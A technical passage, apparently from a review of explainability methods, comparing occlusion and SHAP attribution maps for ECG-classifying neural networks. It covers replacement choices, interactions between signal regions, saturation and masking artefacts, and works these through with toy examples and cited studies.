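This matters for ECGs because some leads are exact combinations of others. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. Conditional replacement would give lead III credit even if the network ignored it, which would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which leads the network uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found a comparable effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

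They also compared the two kinds of score on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This is a fair test of what moves the model's output, but it somewhat favours marginal scores because the replacement procedure is close to how those scores work. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also uses causal arguments to conclude that the marginal version is preferable.

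The best argument for conditional replacement is that we learn little about how a network handles real signals by testing it on impossible ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this on generated data where they knew which features mattered. The data had 10,000 points with 20 features each. In ordinary points all the features agreed with one another, and in the 1% that were outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had almost no noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level they tried. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement spliced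 together features from different points, which produced new outliers, and the model responded to those. In the same way, pasting other patients' heartbeats into a regular rhythm could create irregularities that a network trained to detect them would respond to.

Marginal scores can also hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar because related features still carried the information.

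Covert and colleagues add a theoretical reason for conditional replacement. It is the only rule that makes predictions from a subset of regions consistent with both the laws of probability and the data distribution. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the conditional u(S) is the true probability of the diagnosis given only the intact regions, so a region's score measures how informative it is about the diagnosis.

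Chen, Janizek and their co-authors conclude that marginal scores suit questions about a particular model, while conditional scores suit questions about the process that produced the data. In their simulated drug-response experiment, based on leukaemia patients' gene activity, 40 of 1,000 genes mattered, and the conditional ranking found more of them. By this reasoning, a hospital that audits an ECG network should start with marginal scores, and a researcher looking for new signs of disease should start with conditional ones. Frye's objection still applies to the audit, because a marginal score mixes the network's use of a heartbeat with its reaction to a spliced one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on plausible inputs. Blöbaum and Minorics had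 argued for marginal replacement with Janzing four years earlier, so the concern about implausible inputs has persuaded some of its supporters.

In practice, the choice between marginal and conditional replacements often depends on the available software. Drawing conditional replacements for an ECG requires a second model that generates plausible heartbeats from any set of intact regions. Chen, Covert and their co-authors note that such models are hard to check, because the true conditional distributions are unknown except in very simple cases. They knew of no algorithm designed to compute conditional Shapley values for deep networks. A published SHAP map of a signal is therefore most likely marginal unless its makers say otherwise.

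### SHAP maps of single heartbeats

Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, compared four SHAP explainers (KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and a permutation explainer) on the same convolutional network. They used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour recordings with a label for each heartbeat, and cut it into segments of 216 samples (0.6 seconds) around each spike. The network reached 98.3% accuracy on validation data, but accuracy fell to 73.5% when they added recordings from a second collection.

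Beck and John compared the maps by eye. For one heartbeat, the permutation explainer and KernelSHAP produced detailed maps with abrupt jumps, while GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP produced smoother ones. They judged the smoother maps easier to interpret and used those two methods to examine one example of each abnormal beat type. Both methods highlighted the pacemaker's sharp peak in a beat triggered by a pacemaker, and the widened spike caused by left bundle branch block, a conduction fault. For a premature beat from the main chambers, they highlighted a trough that doctors do not use for this diagnosis, although the network had classified the beat correctly. The maps also varied between beats of the same type.

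Smoothness is weak evidence that a map is accurate. Sampling too few coalitions can make a map jagged, but the correct scores of neighbouring samples can also differ sharply, and Beck and John had no reference map to distinguish the two cases. Their results for premature beats from the upper chambers show how a map can still be useful. Doctors recognise these beats mainly because they come early, but a network that processes one beat at a time cannot compare the intervals between beats. Its precision for this class was only 0.52, and the highlighted regions did not consistently match a doctor's reasoning. The problem was in the network's input, so a different SHAP algorithm would not have solved it.

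Beck and John also asked five medical professionals which of two kinds of explanation they preferred. One was an ECG coloured by importance. The other showed the recording beside an average signal for the predicted arrhythmia and a counterfactual, a minimally altered version that the network would classify as normal. All five preferred the coloured ECG. Several found the counterfactual unclear because its waveform didn't look realistic, and one expected it to become chaotic with several leads. The survey did not ask them to choose among the four SHAP methods. An occlusion map can be drawn as the same kind of coloured ECG, so their preference supports attribution maps in general rather than SHAP over occlusion.

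## Redundant and cooperating parts of a signal: why the two rankings diverge

An occlusion map and a SHAP map of the same recording can disagree even when both use the same replacement values and explain the same output, because they summarize a region's contribution differently. Occlusion measures what a region adds when every other region is intact, while SHAP averages what it adds over all coalitions of the other regions. The two scores are equal if the region adds the same amount regardless of which other regions are intact. They differ when its contribution depends on the other regions, either because another region carries the same evidence (redundancy) or because the region contributes only in combination with another (synergy).

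Three regions are enough to show both effects. In the examples below, A, B and C each equal 1 when the corresponding region is intact and 0 when its values are replaced. A short formula stands in for the network.

### Two beats with the same anomaly

Suppose A and B each contain a premature beat of the same shape, and C contains a weaker sign of the same disorder. The network responds to the stronger of the two beats, as max pooling would, so its output is

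u = 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.2·C

The model outputs 0.8 for the intact recording. When A is replaced, the beat in B still contributes the full 0.6, so the output stays at 0.8 and A's occlusion score is 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Replacing C lowers the output to 0.6, so C scores 0.2. The occlusion map therefore highlights the weak sign in C and leaves both abnormal beats blank.

The Shapley value averages a region's contribution over the six orders in which the three regions can be restored. A adds 0.6 in the three orders that restore it before B and nothing in the other three, so it averages 0.3. B also averages 0.3, and C adds 0.2 in every order, so the beats now rank above the weak sign.

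Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the same problem with a toy network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, so methods that change one input at a time may underestimate both. The gradient is also zero at that point, so a plain gradient map would miss them too.

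SHAP reduces this problem but does not remove it. If k beats show the same anomaly, each gets a Shapley value of 0.6/k. Each beat ties with C at 0.2 when there are three beats and falls below it at 0.15 when there are four. A ten-second resting ECG has about twelve beats, so if all of them showed the anomaly, each would get 0.05. Both maps would then rank the weak sign C above every single beat, although the beats together contribute three times as much. Users can avoid this by scoring the beats as one region.

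### An interval that needs both ends

Some evidence lies in the relation between two parts of a signal. A network can recognise a lengthened interval from the P wave to the spike only if it receives both of them. Let A contain the P wave, B the spike and C an unrelated sign of the same disorder:

u = 0.5·A·B + 0.3·C

The intact recording again gives 0.8. Replacing A destroys the interval and lowers the output to 0.3, so A has an occlusion score of 0.5. B also scores 0.5, and C scores 0.3. In the average over orders, A adds 0.5 only in the three of six orders that restore it after B, so it scores 0.25, as does B. C still scores 0.3 and moves from last place to first.

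| Example | Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beats | Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two beats | Shapley | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Interval | Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Interval | Shapley | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Occlusion counts the interval's 0.5 twice, once for each end. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, treat this double counting as a fault. In their example, a network that recognises a study room adds 3 if a book is present and another 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. The Shapley value splits the 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets about 3.67 and the desk and lamp get about 0.67 each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the other two objects 2 each, which adds up to 9 although the output is 5.

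Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign an object's independent effect only to that object, divide a joint effect only among the objects that produce it, and make those shares add up to exactly the whole joint effect. The Shapley value meets all three requirements, while occlusion violates the last. However, that requirement is the efficiency axiom applied to each joint effect, so it matters only if the goal is to divide up the output. Occlusion's value of 2 correctly describes what happens when the lamp disappears.

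Software that approximates Shapley values doesn't always split joint evidence this way. DeepSHAP's multipliers follow the Rescale rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues show can mislead when a network computes the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 3 and 2 and a baseline of zeros, the rule gives all the credit, 2, to the smaller input and none to the larger. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, because neither input raises the output without the other. A DeepSHAP map of an interval could therefore highlight one end and leave the other blank, which neither exact method would do in the example above. To correct such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues devised a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

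### Splitting the output into interaction terms

Both examples follow from one rule, which holds for any network. It uses the same kind of pieces into which the earlier two-region example broke down, here called interaction terms. There is one term m(T) for each set T of regions, and u(S) is the sum of m(T) over all sets T that lie inside S. The terms follow one after another from the smallest set upwards:

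- m(∅) = u(∅), the output for the fully replaced signal
- m({A}) = u({A}) − u(∅), what A adds on its own
- m({A, B}) = u({A, B}) − u({A}) − u({B}) + u(∅), what the pair adds beyond its members' separate effects

In general, m(T) is u(T) minus the terms of all smaller sets inside T. Game theorists call m(T) the Harsanyi dividend. In the two-beat example, m({A}) and m({B}) are both 0.6 and m({A, B}) is −0.6, because the second beat adds nothing to the first. In the interval example, A and B have no separate effects, and m({A, B}) is 0.5. In both examples, C has its own term and no interactions.

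Replacing region i alone destroys every term whose set contains i and leaves the rest untouched, so

occlusion score of i = sum of m(T) over all T that contain i

For the Shapley value, think of restoring the regions in random order. The term m(T) appears at the moment when the last member of T returns. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each earns an equal share:

Shapley value of i = sum of m(T) / |T| over all T that contain i

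For beat A, occlusion gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and Shapley gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For the P wave, occlusion gives 0.5 and Shapley gives 0.25.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses these sums to place explanation methods on a scale. A region's pure effect is m({i}), the change in output when only that region is restored to the fully replaced signal. Its partial effect is the Shapley value, which includes a reduced share of each interaction, and its full effect is the occlusion score. In the paper's example, three inputs each add 1 on their own, inputs 1 and 2 together add another 1, and all three together add a further 1. Input 1 then has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 and a full effect of 3.

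They also applied the scale to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, "but" lowered the rating. Its Shapley value and its full effect were both positive, because "but" interacted strongly with "bad" and with "enjoyable". Occlusion and SHAP therefore agreed on the sign, and only the score of the word in isolation had the opposite sign. Text is also a sequence, and the example shows that trained networks can learn combinations of this kind.

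Users can check for interactions by comparing the sum of the occlusion scores with u(D) − u(∅). The sum counts each m(T) once for every member of T, whereas u(D) − u(∅) counts it once. A smaller sum means that redundancy dominates, as with the two beats (0.2 against 0.8), and a larger sum means that synergy dominates, as with the interval (1.3 against 0.8). With a fixed baseline, the check needs only one extra run, on the fully replaced signal. Equal totals don't prove that the regions act independently, because redundancy and synergy can cancel out. With two redundant beats worth 0.6 and an unrelated interval also worth 0.6, the occlusion scores are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, the same as u(D) − u(∅).

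Comparing each region's pure and full effects is more informative because it shows which regions interact. A region with a large pure effect and a small full effect is redundant, and the reverse pattern indicates synergy. If no interaction involves more than two regions, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the two effects, so computing it for fifty regions takes only 102 runs of the network with a fixed baseline. This shortcut fails when the network combines three or more beats. For example, three redundant beats might each have a pure effect of 0.6 and a full effect of 0, but their Shapley values would be 0.2 rather than the midpoint of 0.3.

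Redundancy also depends on how the software removes regions. With conditional replacement, the intact neighbours help to predict the missing part, so removing it has little effect. When Covert and colleagues approximated conditional replacement for an image of a handwritten digit, removing one pixel at a time barely affected the network's loss and produced a noisy map.

### When the order must agree

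Users often care only about which region comes first, and interactions don't always change that. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove a well-known identity that shows when they do. It covers every score that averages a region's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the coalition's size, a family that game theorists call semivalues. For the Shapley values of regions A and B among d regions, the identity becomes

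φ_A − φ_B = Σ w(S) × [ u(S ∪ {A}) − u(S ∪ {B}) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither A nor B, and w(S) = 1 / [(d − 1) × C(d − 2, |S|)]. These weights add up to 1, so the difference between the two Shapley values is a weighted average, over all S, of the output with A added to S minus the output with B added instead.

Occlusion is also a semivalue, and *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) lists its counterpart for scoring training examples, the leave-one-out score, as one. Occlusion puts all its weight on the largest coalition, so the gap between its scores for A and B comes from a single comparison, in which S contains every region except A and B.

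The identity explains both reversals. To compare A with C in the examples, S can either be empty or contain only B, and each case has a weight of 1/2.

| Example | A against C, nothing else intact | A against C, B intact | Shapley gap (average) | Occlusion gap (B intact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beats | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Interval | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.2 |

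With only two regions, the empty set is the only possible context, so both methods give the same gap between the two scores and rank the regions in the same order. In the earlier two-region example, the occlusion scores were 0.6 and 0.4 and the Shapley values were 0.5 and 0.3, a gap of 0.2 in each case. With more regions, the methods can rank a pair in opposite orders only if which region adds more to the output depends on the context.

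If one region contributes more than another in every context, SHAP and occlusion rank the pair the same way. They can also agree when there are some exceptions, because the Shapley value is an average over contexts. But that average can also reverse occlusion's ranking. With fifty regions, there are about 281 trillion contexts for each pair, and the one that occlusion uses, with all the other regions present, has a weight of only 1/49 in the difference between the Shapley values. A region that ranks far above another by occlusion can therefore have a lower Shapley value if it contributes slightly less when other regions are missing.

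How much the two rankings can diverge depends on the network's architecture. If the network averages local scores over the recording, the interaction terms between distant beats are exactly zero on the logit scale, so any disagreement must come from interactions between neighbouring regions. In a network that ends in fully connected layers, such as AttiaNet, distant beats can also interact.

One controlled comparison suggests that the differences can be modest in real models. Covert and colleagues trained a model to predict from 12 census features whether a person earns more than $50,000, then varied how the effects of removing features were summarized while keeping the replacement method fixed. For one person, the scores from removing single features differed from those of the other summaries, a difference they tentatively attribute to saturation. Across 256 people, though, the Shapley values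 were about as close to the single-feature removal scores as to Banzhaf values. This result may not carry over to ECGs, whose repeated beats give a network more opportunity for redundancy than census features do.

### Confident predictions shrink the scores

Saturation, the flattening of an output near its limit, affects a sigmoid even when the regions contribute independently to the logit. Take a network with

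logit = −3 + 4A + 3B + 2C

The intact recording has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Replacing A lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.881. The table compares the scores for both outputs.

| Output | Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Occlusion and Shapley | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Probability | Occlusion | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| Probability | Shapley | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

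The order is A, B, C in every row, as the identity requires, because A adds more to the logit than B in every context and a sigmoid never reverses an order. On the probability scale, however, the three occlusion scores add up to only 0.18, although the probability rises by 0.95. A's occlusion score is also about seven and a half times C's, although A adds only twice as much to the logit. The Shapley values add up to 0.95, as the efficiency property requires.

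The sigmoid creates redundancy that the logit doesn't have. The interaction term m({A, B}) is zero on the logit scale, but on the probability scale it is 0.982 − 0.731 − 0.5 + 0.047 ≈ −0.20, because either region alone already raises the probability a long way. For an uncertain prediction, the effect is reversed. If the logit is −6 + 2A + 2B + 2C, the intact recording has a probability of 0.5 and each region gets an occlusion score of 0.38. The three scores add up to 1.14, more than twice the actual rise in probability of 0.50.

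Small occlusion scores are a problem because other errors don't shrink with them. A change caused by the replacement values can easily hide a score of 0.016. Rounding can even make every region's score exactly zero when the network is very confident, because in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. Computing occlusion scores from the logit avoids both problems, but it doesn't help with the two beats if their redundancy arises inside the network, before the logit.

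### Two linear fits of one network

Each map can also be treated as a simple model of the network, which helps explain the disagreement. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods, including occlusion and KernelSHAP, each fit a linear model to the network around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. KernelSHAP uses many different coalitions, while occlusion uses only inputs with one region replaced, and its linear model predicts the fall in the output.

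Covert and colleagues describe both methods as fitting the same model, a constant plus one score for each intact region, to the values u(S). If the fit counts only the intact signal and the signals that lack one region, the scores are the occlusion scores, and with the KernelSHAP weights they are the Shapley values. With three regions, the occlusion fit has four outputs to match and four unknowns, so it matches them exactly. For the two-beat example, the fitted models are 0.6 + 0.2C for occlusion and 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C for SHAP.

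| Intact regions | Network | Occlusion fit | SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The occlusion fit is exact when at least one of the two beats is present, and wrong by 0.6 when both are missing. The SHAP fit is exact when both beats are present or both are missing, and wrong by 0.3 when only one is missing. Which fit describes the network better depends on which altered recordings matter.

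Han and colleagues formalize this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let δ be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any model in the chosen class of simple models achieves. For any explanation from that class, however well it fits the inputs it was meant for, there is another set of inputs on which its worst error is at least δ. The proof finds the input where the explanation's error is largest and builds a set of inputs around the original input that includes it. By definition, that error is at least δ. In the two-beat example, δ is 0.15. An additive model cannot represent the joint effect of −0.6 between A and B, so the sizes of its errors on the four combinations of A and B must add up to at least 0.6, and at least one error must be 0.15 or more.

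The theorem is less restrictive in practice than its name suggests. If the network is linear in the regions, δ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, but occlusion and SHAP already agree in that case. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that some bad set of inputs exists, but that set may contain recordings that no patient could produce. It rules out only an explanation that is best for all purposes, so one method could still beat another on every recording that a user cares about.

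In experiments by Han and colleagues, occlusion and KernelSHAP also gave similar scores for 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic features. Both identified unimportant features well when the test replaced features with zeros, but gradient methods did better when the test added small random noise. The larger difference was between methods that remove a feature and methods that change it slightly. On a linear model, both removal methods return the weight multiplied by the input value, while gradients return the weight itself.

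### Matching the score to the question

Occlusion directly tests whether a prediction depends on a particular part of a recording, provided that the replacement resembles the real loss. For example, an engineer worried about a loose electrode may want to know whether losing 0.2 seconds of a recording would change the diagnosis. In the two-beat example, losing either beat alone would not change it, although a Shapley value of 0.3 would wrongly suggest a large fall in the model's output. In the interval example, losing the P wave lowers the output by 0.5, twice its Shapley value.

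SHAP is the better method for a cardiologist who wants to review all the evidence behind a prediction. In the two-beat example, the occlusion map would highlight the weak sign but neither abnormal beat. SHAP marks all three, though its scores are diluted, as described above, if the anomaly repeats in every beat. SHAP is also the natural choice when the scores have to add up, for example to report what share of a rise in predicted risk came from each lead.

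Redundancy can hide a fault from an audit. Suppose A is an artefact of one recording device, B is a real abnormal beat, and the network predicts disease when either is present. Occlusion gives the artefact a score of zero, so an auditor might conclude that the network does not use it, but a healthy patient recorded on the same device would receive a false diagnosis. The artefact's Shapley value of 0.3 would reveal the fault. Its pure effect of 0.6 would reveal it more clearly, because it measures what the artefact does when no other evidence is present. Measuring it, though, requires running the network on a signal in which replacement values fill everything except one short stretch, so the result depends heavily on those values.

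## What replaces the removed stretch: masking artefacts

Replacement values can leave a region's evidence in place, add patterns of their own or produce a signal unlike anything in the training data. The examples above ignored these effects and assumed that replacing a region only removes its evidence. A masking artefact is a change in the output caused by the replacement values or the edges of the replaced region, rather than by the loss of information. If replacement values matter as much for occlusion as Sarpong and Commey think they do for Shapley-based methods, two occlusion maps made with different values could differ as much as an occlusion map and a SHAP map made with the same values.

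### Seven ways to fill a gap

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) divides the replacement values for signals into two groups. Values in the first group, such as constants and noise, are meant to add as little information as possible. Those in the second are copied from another signal, so they add real but different information. The table also includes the signal's own mean, linear interpolation and generated infill.

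| Replacement | What it destroys | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Shape and level | Adds jumps at the borders and a flat line |
| Signal's own mean | Shape | Keeps the average level; adds jumps and a flat line |
| Average training signal | What sets this recording apart | Keeps any pattern that most recordings share |
| Noise | Shape | Adds rapid fluctuations |
| Linear interpolation | Peaks and curves inside the region | Keeps the level and slope between the borders |
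| Samples from other signals | This patient's waveform | Adds another patient's waveform, often out of rhythm |
| Generated infill | Details that the rest of the signal doesn't predict | Adds a plausible waveform, which may restore the evidence |

The meaning of a zero depends on the signal's units. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026), which uses pressure sensors on an aerofoil, a pressure coefficient of zero means no aerodynamic load. In an ECG scaled from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest voltage in the range, usually below the heart's resting line. If the software has already subtracted each recording's mean, filling the removed stretch with zeros is the same as filling it with the recording's mean.

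The average training signal also depends on preprocessing. If the software has cut the data into single heartbeats centred on the spike, the average is a typical heartbeat with a spike. If the recordings start at arbitrary moments, the spikes fall at different times and the average is almost flat. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* proposes averaging one prototype from each class, which gives rare classes the same influence as common ones.

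Linear interpolation draws a straight line from the last intact sample before the gap to the first one after it. This avoids jumps, but it can preserve the feature that the mask was meant to remove. For example, the ST segment, the short stretch between the spike and the T wave, normally lies on the resting line but can rise or sink when the heart muscle gets too little blood (ischaemia). If the whole segment has risen, a line drawn between its two ends is just as high, so the masked signal still contains the elevation.

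Copying samples from another recording gives realistic values, but the scores then depend on how the two recordings differ. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several draws (ten in their experiments) and draw from each class separately so that a common class doesn't dominate. They cite earlier experiments in which replacing the stretch with real samples gave explanations at least as faithful as replacing it with constants, but they recommend constants when the available signals differ widely, as unaligned ECGs do.

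Filling the removed stretch with generated signal approximates drawing a replacement conditioned on the rest of the recording. If the other beats make a region predictable, the replacement will resemble the original, so the region can score close to zero even if the network uses it.

### A stretch that matches the baseline scores zero

Suppose a network detects pauses in the heartbeat, and a recording is flat at zero from 4 to 7 seconds. The baseline is also zero.

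1. Occlusion writes zeros over the samples from 5.0 to 5.2 seconds. They are already zero, so the input and the output stay the same and the score is 0.
2. For each coalition S, SHAP compares the output with this region intact and with it replaced. The two inputs are identical whichever other regions are intact, so every marginal contribution is 0, and so is the Shapley value.
3. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP multiply by the difference between the recording and the baseline, which is 0 here.

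Every region in the pause scores 0, although the pause is the reason for the diagnosis. If the user instead copied normal beats into the pause, the logit might fall from 4 to −2. A score of 0 means that these replacement values didn't change the logit, but the network may still rely on the stretch.

The zero baseline distorts the other SHAP scores as well. The fully replaced signal is one ten-second pause, so the network may give it about as high a logit as the original. The scores add up to u(D) − u(∅), so their sum would then be close to zero even though the network is confident.

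Recorded data can also contain evidence of this kind. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined classifiers that distinguish drawing a gun from other arm gestures. One classifier, which was not a neural network, relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor lowered the arm. A baseline without a dip at that point would have hidden this reliance.

More generally, attribution scores miss whatever the baseline shares with the recording. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) argue that an all-zero ECG is a poor baseline because it matches no physiological state, whereas cardiologists compare recordings with a normal one. They used an ECG recorded while the person was sitting and shifted it by up to one heartbeat to best overlap the recording being explained. Without this alignment, a spike in one signal can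 line up with a flat stretch in the other, producing scores unrelated to the heart's condition.

Getnet and colleagues tested the baseline with Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network that recognised seven activities, such as walking and running, from the ECGs of 54 people. The network was 98.5% accurate. The P and T waves received high scores and the spikes low ones, which they attribute to exercise altering the spikes least. The baseline could also contribute, because a shift that maximises overlap lines up the spikes and leaves little difference between them. They did not compare the result numerically with a zero baseline.

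A practical check is to compute the map with two very different baselines, such as zeros and beats from other patients. If a flat stretch scores zero with the first baseline and high with the second, the model's output depends on that stretch being flat.

### Do the scores follow amplitude?

Small waves can receive too little credit even when they differ from the baseline. If a network were linear, occlusion and SHAP would both score each sample by its weight times its difference from the baseline. An ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts would then need ten times the weight of a 1-millivolt spike to receive the same score per sample.

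Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, looked for this effect in 13 gradient-based attribution methods. They trained four convolutional networks of the same design on PTB-XL, each to detect one condition. Two of the conditions show mainly in low-voltage stretches, ischaemia in the ST segment and atrioventricular block in the interval from the P wave to the spike. The other two, right and left bundle branch block, change the shape of the spike. The networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

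The comparison uses two heartbeats from each correctly detected case, each stretched to 500 time steps, and keeps only the positive scores. Two cardiologists marked the part of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines use for each diagnosis. Coverage is the percentage of the total positive score that falls inside the marked part. The table compares some of the methods with random scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards through the layers. Its SIGN variant uses only the sign of the input.

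| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 58.3 | 14.7 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 55.5 | 34.7 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| LRP | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

When the spike was the sign of the condition, DeepSHAP put more than 90% of its positive scores there. In ischaemia, it put only 14.7% on the ST segment, less than half the share that random scores put there. Checking DeepSHAP only on bundle branch blocks would not have revealed its poor result in ischaemia. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random for at least one condition.

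Gumpfer and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the size of each score and the size of the voltage. It averaged 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.32 for DeepSHAP. Amplitude alone doesn't explain DeepSHAP's result in ischaemia, because Integrated Gradients followed the voltage more closely and still put twice as much attribution on the ST segment. The researchers suspect that subtracting a baseline causes large errors when the baseline and the recording differ greatly.

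The study measures agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness to the network. Ischaemia can also change the T wave, and if the network relied on that, a faithful map would have low coverage. But LRP and its SIGN variant put 4.6% and 63.8% on the ST segment for the same network and recordings, and these can't both be good descriptions of what the network uses. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they developed the SIGN variants, and they ran all methods through the same published procedure.

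The study left out occlusion and other removal methods because altered inputs can be unlike real ECGs, so it doesn't show whether occlusion would have done better. Occlusion might do well on ischaemia. Writing zeros over a raised ST segment puts it back on the resting line, where it normally lies, and the jumps at the borders are small. Occlusion would also measure the network's actual response to that change, and the response can be large even if the change in voltage is small.

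### Jumps at the borders

Replacement values rarely join the intact signal smoothly, and convolutional filters respond strongly to sudden changes. For example, the signal might be a sine wave of amplitude 1 that repeats once a second and is sampled 100 times a second. A first-difference filter, with weights −1 and 1, subtracts each sample from the next.

1. On the intact wave, the filter's output never exceeds about 0.063, because neighbouring samples are so similar.
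2. Now write zeros over one full cycle that starts at a peak. The signal drops from 1 to 0 at the first border and jumps from 0 back to 1 at the second. The filter returns −1.0 and 1.0, about 16 times its largest value on the real wave.
3. Suppose a later unit subtracts 0.5 from the filter's output and sets negative results to zero. It returns 0 everywhere on the real wave and 0.5 at the second border.
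4. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so it passes the edge on to the next layer.

If that unit raises the class score, removing the cycle raises the output, and the region gets a negative score even if the cycle carried no evidence against the class. If the unit lowers the class score, the region looks important. The effect also depends on where the border falls. A window that starts where the wave crosses zero produces no jump, although it removes an equally long stretch of the wave.

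The same thing can happen on an ECG. The five-weight filter described at the start returns 1 when the voltage climbs by 0.1 millivolts per sample. A T wave that rises by 0.3 millivolts over 50 samples climbs by only 0.006 per sample, so the filter returns 0.06. Setting samples at the top of that T wave to zero creates a jump of 0.3 millivolts where the signal resumes, and the filter returns 0.9 there, much as it would at the start of a heartbeat.

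Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the sine wave is worse than zeros. It typically changes by about 1.0 from one sample to the next, so the whole region contains jumps as large as the two edges that zeros create. Linear interpolation leaves no jump because it joins the two peaks with a flat line at 1, but it raises the average level of that stretch from 0 to 1.

Masking causes a related problem for networks that use a signal's frequency content, as some vibration monitors do. *Dealing with missing data* (2015), on gaps in a space mission's measurements, explains that cutting holes in a signal spreads the power at each frequency to neighbouring frequencies, in a pattern set by the shape of the holes. Regularly spaced gaps create false peaks in the spectrum. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that if a classifier relies on frequencies, removing a spike changes the output indirectly,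 so the attribution map marks that moment as important even though the classifier never used its timing.

Overlapping windows smooth the occlusion map, but each altered signal that enters the network still contains jumps at the window's edges. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes occluding EEGs with 50-sample windows that move 25 samples at a time, partly to reduce abrupt transitions between neighbouring windows.

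Signal engineers fade the edges instead. *Time-Frequency Analysis of Gravitational Wave Data* (2020) describes windows that rise and fall over 0.4 seconds. That is half a heartbeat in an ECG, so the fade has to be much shorter there. On the sine wave, a linear fade over ten samples splits the jump of 1.0 into steps of 0.1, still about 1.6 times the largest change between neighbouring samples in the original signal. A longer fade hides the edge better but either leaves part of the region's evidence in place or alters the signal next to it.

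### Unfamiliar inputs

A network's output is reliable only for signals similar to its training data. Every removal method runs the network on signals that no patient produced, but SHAP's signals differ much more from the original recording than occlusion's do. The table assumes fifty regions and one lead.

| | Occlusion | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the recording replaced | 2% | About half on average |
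| Borders between original and replacement values | At most 2 | About 25 when a random half of the regions is intact |
| Uses the output for the fully replaced signal | No | Yes |

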